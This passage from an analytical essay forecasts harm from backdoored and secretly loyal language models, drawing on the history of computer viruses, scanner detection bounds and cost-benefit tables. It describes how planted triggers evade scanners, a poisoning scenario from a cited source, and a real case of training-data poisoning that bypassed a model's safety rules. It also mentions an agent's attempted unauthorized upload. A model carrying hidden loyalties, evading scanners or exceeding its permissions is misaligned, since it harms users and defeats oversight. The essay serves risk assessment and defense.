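So a forecast can't be based on a single typical agent. Suppose someone triggers the same backdoor in 1,000 agents. The losses below are invented.

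| What the agent can do | Agents | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft text for a person to read | 900 | $0 | $0 |
| Send e-mail | 90 | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| Run commands with company passwords | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |

The ten most powerful agents account for 99 percent of the loss. A random sample of 100 agents would have about a one in three chance of including none of them.

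Permissions make a backdoor's payload less likely to succeed than a virus's payload was on a 1992 PC. But each success can do much more damage, because an agent may have access to accounts on many systems. An attacker who can send the trigger by e-mail also has a better chance of setting off the backdoor. There is good evidence that permissions can block a payload, since Cohere's test environment stopped Qwen's upload. But forecasters would also need to know how much access companies actually give their agents, which the backdoor experiments don't measure.

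### Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling a downloaded one

In 1992, each owner of a PC infected with the Michelangelo virus had to find and remove it. The provider of a hosted model can replace the weights on its own servers, and all its customers stop using the backdoored version, even if they haven't heard of the problem. But the provider needs a clean replacement, and the previous version may have the same backdoor if the developer trained both on the same data. Replacing the model also doesn't fix any insecure code that the backdoored version has already written for customers.

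Nobody can do the same for downloaded weights. Hugging Face can disable a page, but other distributors and users may still have copies, as happened with the malicious files it removed in 2026. Lambert and Brand note that a company may download a model once and run a large service from its own copy. Hugging Face would see one download and could not know which machines to warn.

Derivatives make a model harder to recall. Lambert and Brand find derivatives through a tag that names the parent model, so they miss any copy without the tag. They also leave out models with five or fewer downloads and versions converted for use on personal computers. These exclusions make sense for measuring which models developers build on, but someone recalling a backdoored model would want to find the converted copies too.

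How much central withdrawal helps depends on when someone finds the backdoor. Suppose 10,000 customers use a backdoored model. After the discovery, the provider replaces the hosted version within a day, while owners of downloaded copies remove a tenth of the remaining copies each month. One measure of exposure is the customer-month, meaning one customer using the model for one month.

| Backdoor found after | Hosted | Downloaded |
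|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 10,300 | 110,000 |
| 9 months | About 90,300 | 190,000 |

If someone finds the backdoor after a month, the downloaded version causes more than ten times as much exposure as the hosted one. If they find it after nine months, about as long as the SolarWinds backdoor stayed secret, the downloaded version causes only about twice as much, because most of the hosted model's exposure has already happened by then.

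A provider's central control over a hosted model reduces the share of systems carrying a backdoor, but only after the backdoor is discovered. There is good evidence that downloaded copies remain after a model is removed, much as Conficker infections persisted after the worm was discovered. It is harder to predict how quickly a provider would withdraw a profitable model on uncertain evidence.

### The closest historical cases

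The closest case to a backdoor in a hosted model is SolarWinds, where one trusted supplier delivered the backdoor to thousands of customers. The main difference is that SolarWinds' customers had to clean their own networks, while a model's provider could do much of the cleanup centrally.

A downloaded model with a planted backdoor is most like XZ Utils, a free component that other people built into their products. The XZ Utils backdoor was discovered within weeks. If a backdoored model had been popular for a year, Log4j would be a better guide to the cleanup, because many organizations did not know which of their systems contained Log4j.

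The year 2000 problem is the closest match for a backdoor trigger that nobody planted. Nobody meant any harm, similar faults existed in many programs, and a date set them off. But programmers knew the date decades ahead and could search for the fault in readable code. Nobody has a list of the triggers a model has picked up, so the lack of widespread failures in January 2000 is little reassurance about models.

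The table compares model backdoors with a typical PC virus of the early 1990s.

| Difference | Factor it changes | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have to copy the model | Share that are carriers | Down for obscure models, up at the start for popular ones | Good for copies and fine-tuning, weak for traits passed through output |
| A few models have most users | Chance that many systems fail together | Up, with little change in the average | Good on usage, no known case of shared failure |
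| A trigger needs no author | Share that are carriers, and chance the trigger fires | Up | Laboratory models only |
| Nobody aims an unplanted trigger | Loss per success | Probably down | Mostly reasoning |
| Attackers can send a trigger to an agent | Chance the trigger fires | Up | Mostly reasoning |
| Permissions limit an agent | Chance the payload succeeds | Down | Good in tests, little known about actual use |
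| An agent can reach many accounts | Loss per success | Up | Mostly reasoning |
| A provider can replace a hosted model | Share that are carriers after discovery | Down | Follows from how hosting works |
| Nobody can recall downloaded weights | Share that are carriers after discovery | Stays high | Good |

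## Turning the record into a forecast for model backdoors

The table compares what people forecast or prepared for with what happened, and names the factor that was furthest off.

| Case | Forecast or preparation | What happened | Verdict | Factor most wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacrime, 1989 | Ruined disks in October | A handful of infections | Overblown | Share that are carriers |
| Tippett's growth curve, 1990 | Up to 8 million PCs affected in two years | About 1.5 million, at IBM's rate | Total within tenfold, curve wrong | Share that are carriers |
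| Michelangelo, 1992 | Up to 5 million infected PCs | 10,000 or fewer struck | Overblown | Share that are carriers |
| IBM's outlook, 1995 | Viruses in programs and on diskettes | Documents and e-mail became the main routes | Underestimated | Share that are carriers |
| CIH in South Korea and Turkey, 1999 | Little preparation | Roughly 300,000 PCs affected in each country | Underestimated | Share that are carriers |
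| Year 2000 problem, among the unprepared | Widespread failures | Few serious problems | Overblown | Loss per success |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $10 billion within a week | No reliable total | Impossible to grade | Loss per success |
| Code Red's return, 2001 | Up to 1 million machines and a "meltdown" | About 275,000 machines, no meltdown | Spread about right, meltdown overblown | Loss per success |
| Conficker, 2009 | A possible attack on the internet | Spam and fake antivirus software | Overblown | Loss per success |
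| WannaCry in the NHS, 2017 | Alerts that nobody followed up | A third of hospital trusts disrupted | Underestimated | Chance the payload succeeds |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Backup plans that assumed some servers would survive | At least $2 billion in losses | Underestimated | Loss per success |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No specific warning | Break-ins at up to 100 chosen customers | Underestimated | Share that are carriers |
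| Log4Shell, 2021 | Mass exploitation | Less than many experts predicted | Too high by an unknown amount | Chance the payload succeeds |

Five of the 13 warnings were at least partly overblown, and people underestimated five of the threats. But writers remember famous scares and famous disasters and forget almost everything else, so the record does not show that a new warning has a five in 13 chance of being overblown. In an invented example, experts assess 1,000 threats, exaggerate 20, underestimate five and get the other 975 about right. If writers remember half of the exaggerated threats, all five underestimated ones and 1 percent of the rest, the record will hold about 25 cases. Overblown warnings will make up 40 percent of those cases, although they were only 2 percent of the original assessments.

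The last column is more useful than the verdicts. Early forecasters mostly misjudged how many machines carried a virus, and later ones mostly misjudged the damage. The worst surprises came from a new route or from many systems failing together. The same selection affects these patterns, but they still suggest which numbers to check first.

### Choosing a reference class

If 10,000 companies ran a model with the same planted backdoor, a forecast of how many would suffer harm would depend heavily on which past cases the forecaster used.

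| Reference class | Companies harmed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Date-triggered viruses | Up to 10,000, minus those that remove the model in time | Michelangelo destroyed data on nearly every infected PC in use on March 6 |
| Worms | Possibly more than 10,000 | Each infected machine attacks others |
| Supply-chain backdoors | About 56 | SolarWinds' attackers broke into about 100 of 18,000 carriers |

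The best comparison depends on how the backdoor reaches a company, who triggers it and who can remove it. A secret phrase planted in a popular model is most like the SolarWinds attack. A model that misbehaves from a certain date is more like the viruses that activated on a set date. Worms are a good comparison only if one hijacked agent can pass the trigger to others, for example by e-mail.

The reference class closest to model backdoors is tiny. Attackers used the SolarWinds backdoor and, as far as anyone knows, never used the one in XZ Utils. One use in two cases is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 99 percent.

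A forecaster can take different factors from different classes. For prevalence, counts of malicious model files at least come from the right websites. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and recorded what each did to the computer. Of these, 23 were malicious, or about 1 in 3,400. Düzgün's scan of the same site found about 1.5 malicious repositories per million, a rate nearly 200 times lower.

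Both counts could be right because the studies measured different things. Digregorio and colleagues selected file types that can run code while loading, while Düzgün searched the whole site for hidden bytes and doctored chat templates. One study counted files and the other counted repositories. Both rates measure how often people upload hostile files. Neither study looked for backdoors in the weights, so the rates don't measure how often people train hidden behavior into a model.

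Veterinarians have a similar problem when they estimate how likely a disease is to enter a country that has none. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), who reviewed methods for showing that herds or countries are free of a disease, write that there are too few similar cases to estimate this probability from data. They suggest treating it as a belief, which may still have a rational basis. An estimate of the chance that someone plants a backdoor in a leading model is also a belief of this kind, and a forecaster should present it as one.

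### What "none found" supports

Suppose researchers scan *n* randomly chosen models and the scanner flags none. If *p* is the prevalence and *s* is the share of backdoored models that the scanner catches, it flags a random model with probability *p*·*s*. Therefore

chance of no flags = (1 − *p*·*s*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n*·*p*·*s*)

The 95 percent upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is

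*p* ≈ 3/(*n*·*s*)

If a scanner that catches half of all backdoors finds none in 1,000 models, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of models with backdoors is 0.6 percent. At that rate, the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face could still include nearly 20,000 backdoored models.

The method is standard in medicine. With a perfect test, *s* is 1 and the bound is 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this bound to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* describes an English survey whose planners assumed that home tests would catch 65 percent of infections. They calculated that 476 tests in an area without a positive result would rule out a prevalence above 1.2 percent. The formula here gives a slightly less cautious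 bound of 1.0 percent.

The bound depends heavily on *s*, which for model backdoors is the least certain number in the formula.

| Share of backdoors the scanner catches | Upper bound after 1,000 clean scans |
|---|---|
| 88% | 0.34% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0% | None |

The 88 percent is the Microsoft scanner's detection rate for one kind of backdoor that researchers planted. A skilled attacker could download a published scanner and keep changing a backdoor until the scanner missed it. For that attacker's models *s* is zero, so we would expect 1,000 clean scans whether there are no such models or thousands. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider defense.

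Attackers may not need much effort to evade Microsoft's scanner, which assumes that a backdoored model will leak its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a test of that assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used only simple random generation rather than Microsoft's full procedure, so it does not give a detection rate for the scanner.

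The way researchers set up a test can also inflate detection rates. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried a list of about 24,000 words and word pieces on them. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender can't count on having it on theirs, especially when the trigger is a person or company the user happens to mention.

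The formula also assumes that the models are a random sample and that each is backdoored independently of the others. A thousand models derived from the same original could all be clean or all be backdoored for the same reason, so they may provide little more evidence than one. Even a random sample of uploads would consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses.

A scanner must also be able to label a model clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a test of one scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. That scanner labeled four of those five "backdoored" and the other 18 models "suspicious", including all 17 clean ones. However many models such a tool scanned, its results could not support a claim that none of them had backdoors.

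A null result is such weak evidence about skilled attackers that the forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) discusses how to combine a count of zero with earlier evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor and a 90 percent chance that none do. 1,000 clean scans reduce the 10 percent to less than 0.1 percent if the scanner catches half of all backdoors, but leave it unchanged if the scanner catches none.

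### An illustrative forecast

The forecast below covers one year and counts installations of AI agents that run on downloaded models and can execute commands. All values are illustrations, not estimates. The last column shows how the expected harm changes if one factor moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Expected harm if only this factor changes |
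|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | $30,000 to $300,000 |
| Share that are carriers | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 0.6% | $600 to $1.8 million |
| Chance the trigger fires | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | $9,000 to $4.5 million |
| Chance the payload succeeds | 5% | 20% | 80% | $22,500 to $360,000 |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million | $9,000 to $900,000 |
| All five together | $0.50 | $90,000 | $12 billion | |

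The low and middle values for carriers are close to the two rates of malicious files, and the high value is a rate that 1,000 clean scans would not rule out. The middle value for the trigger is slightly above the SolarWinds rate. Together, the middle values give 90 carriers and about one successful attack every five or six years.

The share of installations that carry a backdoor widens the forecast range more than any other factor. Its high value is 3,000 times its low one, compared with 500 times for the chance that the trigger fires. An exact count of installations would narrow the overall range only tenfold, so a good survey of models would be a better use of a forecaster's effort. A forecaster worried mainly about the worst outcomes has more reason to study the trigger, which raises the middle forecast the most.

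The total range of 50 cents to $12 billion is too wide to be much use as a forecast, and all five factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The middle figure of $90,000 is not reassuring, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $12 billion loss adds $12 million to the average, more than 100 times that figure. When losses are this heavy-tailed, the average depends mostly on outcomes the forecaster thinks are unlikely.

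### One compromised model with many users

A backdoor in a single popular model needs a separate forecast because it exposes everyone who uses the model at once. For example, a hosted coding model might have 100,000 business customers, and its provider might discover a backdoor after nine months. If attackers had used it against customers at the SolarWinds rate, they would have broken into about 600 companies. At $5 million per company, the losses would total about $3 billion.

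The other customers would also have to pay for checks, because nobody could tell at first which code written in those nine months was safe. If each of the 100,000 companies spent $50,000 checking its code, that would add $5 billion. In this invented example, the cleanup costs more than the attack, and most of it would be necessary even if the attackers had never used the trigger.

| Chance of this happening in a given year | Expected harm per year |
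|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 million |
| 1 in 100 | $80 million |

If the annual probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 97 percent chance of 30 years without such an event. People will therefore have to decide what to do before they have enough experience to tell which row is right.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a more severe version set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an American AI company and work out what its data filters let through. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples. The resulting model writes subtly flawed code only when it recognizes American software, and keeps the rate of flaws within the normal range. Researchers at the company discover the backdoor nine months later, after attacks on banks, military systems and infrastructure.

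For this story to come true, the attackers have to get into the company, understand the filters and get their examples into the training data. The backdoor then has to survive later training, pass the company's tests and stay hidden while the attackers use it. If each of these six steps had a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of the whole sequence would be 1.6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 26 percent. People can forget to multiply these chances when a story is vivid. This story also describes only one way to compromise a model, so it is less likely than the whole group of similar attacks.

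### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution that costs *C* is worth taking when

probability of harm × loss it would avert > *C*

A precaution's break-even probability is its cost divided by the loss it would avert, and the precaution is worth buying if the loss is more likely than that. The figures below are invented for a company that could lose $5 million in a given year through a backdoored agent.

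| Precaution | Annual cost | Loss averted if the attack comes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block uploads the agent does not need | $200 | $4 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Scan the model before using it | $500 | $2 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| Have a person approve risky commands | $20,000 | $4 million | 1 in 200 |
| Train a replacement model in-house | $50 million | $5 million | Never worth it |

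A company that puts the risk at only 1 in 10,000 should still block the uploads, because blocking them saves $400 a year on average and costs $200. The company can make that decision without settling whether model backdoors are a serious threat. On the same estimate, paying someone to approve commands only to guard against backdoors would be a waste.

Many precautions also protect against other problems, and a company should count those benefits too. An agent may follow instructions hidden in a malicious web page, or try to upload a file by mistake, as Qwen may have done. If such problems had a 1 in 100 chance of causing the same loss, human approval would avert an average of $40,000 in losses a year, more than its $20,000 cost.

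The cost has to include delays, false alarms and staff time taken from other work, which people often leave out. Meletis and colleagues describe the same trade-off for animal diseases, where the best surveillance program minimizes the cost of testing plus the expected cost of missing an infection. A company may reasonably spend more than the rule allows to avoid a loss that would bankrupt it. Governments have a different reason to spend more, since a company will probably ignore the losses of its customers and suppliers.

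### The case for high concern

The most serious published warnings are about secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state without telling the people who use or check it. The simplest form is an ordinary backdoor with a password and a fixed payload. In a more advanced form, the model would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own actions. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that such a model may have no fixed trigger for a scanner to find.

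Banerjee and Aarne, Kwon and colleagues in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought all take this threat seriously. Their main worry is that as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal model could train those successors to be loyal to the same person, and they could do the same in turn. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

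If backdoors began to spread from model to model without a person copying them, the virus record would become more relevant, because one of the main differences between viruses and model backdoors would be gone.

The evidence so far is for simpler attacks. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained limited loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to detect the loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne concede that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but think this could change soon.

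They also write that attacks of this general kind are "already happening in the wild". In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used for training, and the text let users get around the model's safety rules. This is stronger evidence than PoisonGPT, because the poison went through a real company's training process. But a researcher did it, and it does not show that anyone used a hidden trigger to harm the model's users.

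*A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites another real model, xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins. The case shows that a released model can favor one person's views without anyone announcing it, but it is not evidence of a planted loyalty.

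### The case for lower concern

Banerjee also gives some of the most detailed reasons for lower concern in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. The essay argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI system develops harmful goals nobody intended.

The person who creates a loyalty probably has to give an AI system instructions in plain language, which the company can log. Defenders can also plant loyalties in their own test models and study what traces they leave. Banerjee counts only about 25 plausible beneficiaries among senior officials and executives, or 500 to 2,000 if technical staff with access are included, so testers could check for loyalty to each. Catching one attacker makes that person's next attempt much harder. Because one attacker is unlikely to get into every AI company, models from different companies can check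 one another's work.

*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* adds that an outside attacker must get in through some part of the training process that defenders control. No backdoor attacks on users have been confirmed, which is also a reason to worry less, at least about criminals, who have easier methods. Johansmeyer argues that extreme losses from cyberattacks in general are less likely than people fear, though that conclusion depends on some doubtful damage totals.

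Much of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. Logs and access controls work best against outsiders, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. A chief executive might be able to switch off the logs or choose who reads them. Government inspectors are only a partial answer. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* argues that the only US agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has the means and motive to plant them.

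Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable model to check its work. The reasons for lower concern are therefore fairly strong for outside attackers and much weaker for powerful insiders. The virus record can't settle how much to worry about powerful insiders, because its closest case is Jia Tan, who earned the right to publish XZ Utils but had far less power than a chief executive.

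Banerjee forecasts that secret loyalties will become a serious risk "probably within a few years". Like Davidson, Banerjee predicts when the danger will begin but gives no probability of harm, so nobody will be able to grade the forecast properly. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, covers how likely various kinds of coup are, but some of those would not need a backdoor. A more useful forecast, or a survey of experts, would give the probability of a specific event by a specific date, such as the probability that, before 2030, two independent laboratories confirm a planted backdoor in a model with more than a million users.

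### What should change the estimate

Some observations would justify changing the numbers in the illustrative forecast.

| Observation | Factor | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratories confirm a planted trigger in a widely used model | Share that are carriers | Up |
| AI systems train their successors with little human checking | Share that are carriers | Up |
| Investigators trace a real break-in to a model's trigger | Chance the trigger fires | Up |
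| More companies let agents make payments or use passwords without approval | Chance the payload succeeds, and loss per success | Up |
| Scanners find nothing in the most-used models, after catching test backdoors designed to evade them | Share that are carriers | Down |
| Agent software blocks risky actions unless the owner allows them | Chance the payload succeeds | Down |
| Investigators routinely check the model after break-ins involving agents and find no trigger | Chance the trigger fires | Down |

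The last of these would be especially valuable because it would provide a count where none exists now. If investigators checked the models in 100 such break-ins and found no triggers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 percent on the share caused by backdoors. This assumes the investigators would recognize any trigger present. If they would recognize only half, the bound would be about 6 percent.

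Government bans, counts of derivative models and new laboratory attacks should change the estimate very little, unless an attack is much cheaper or easier than earlier ones.
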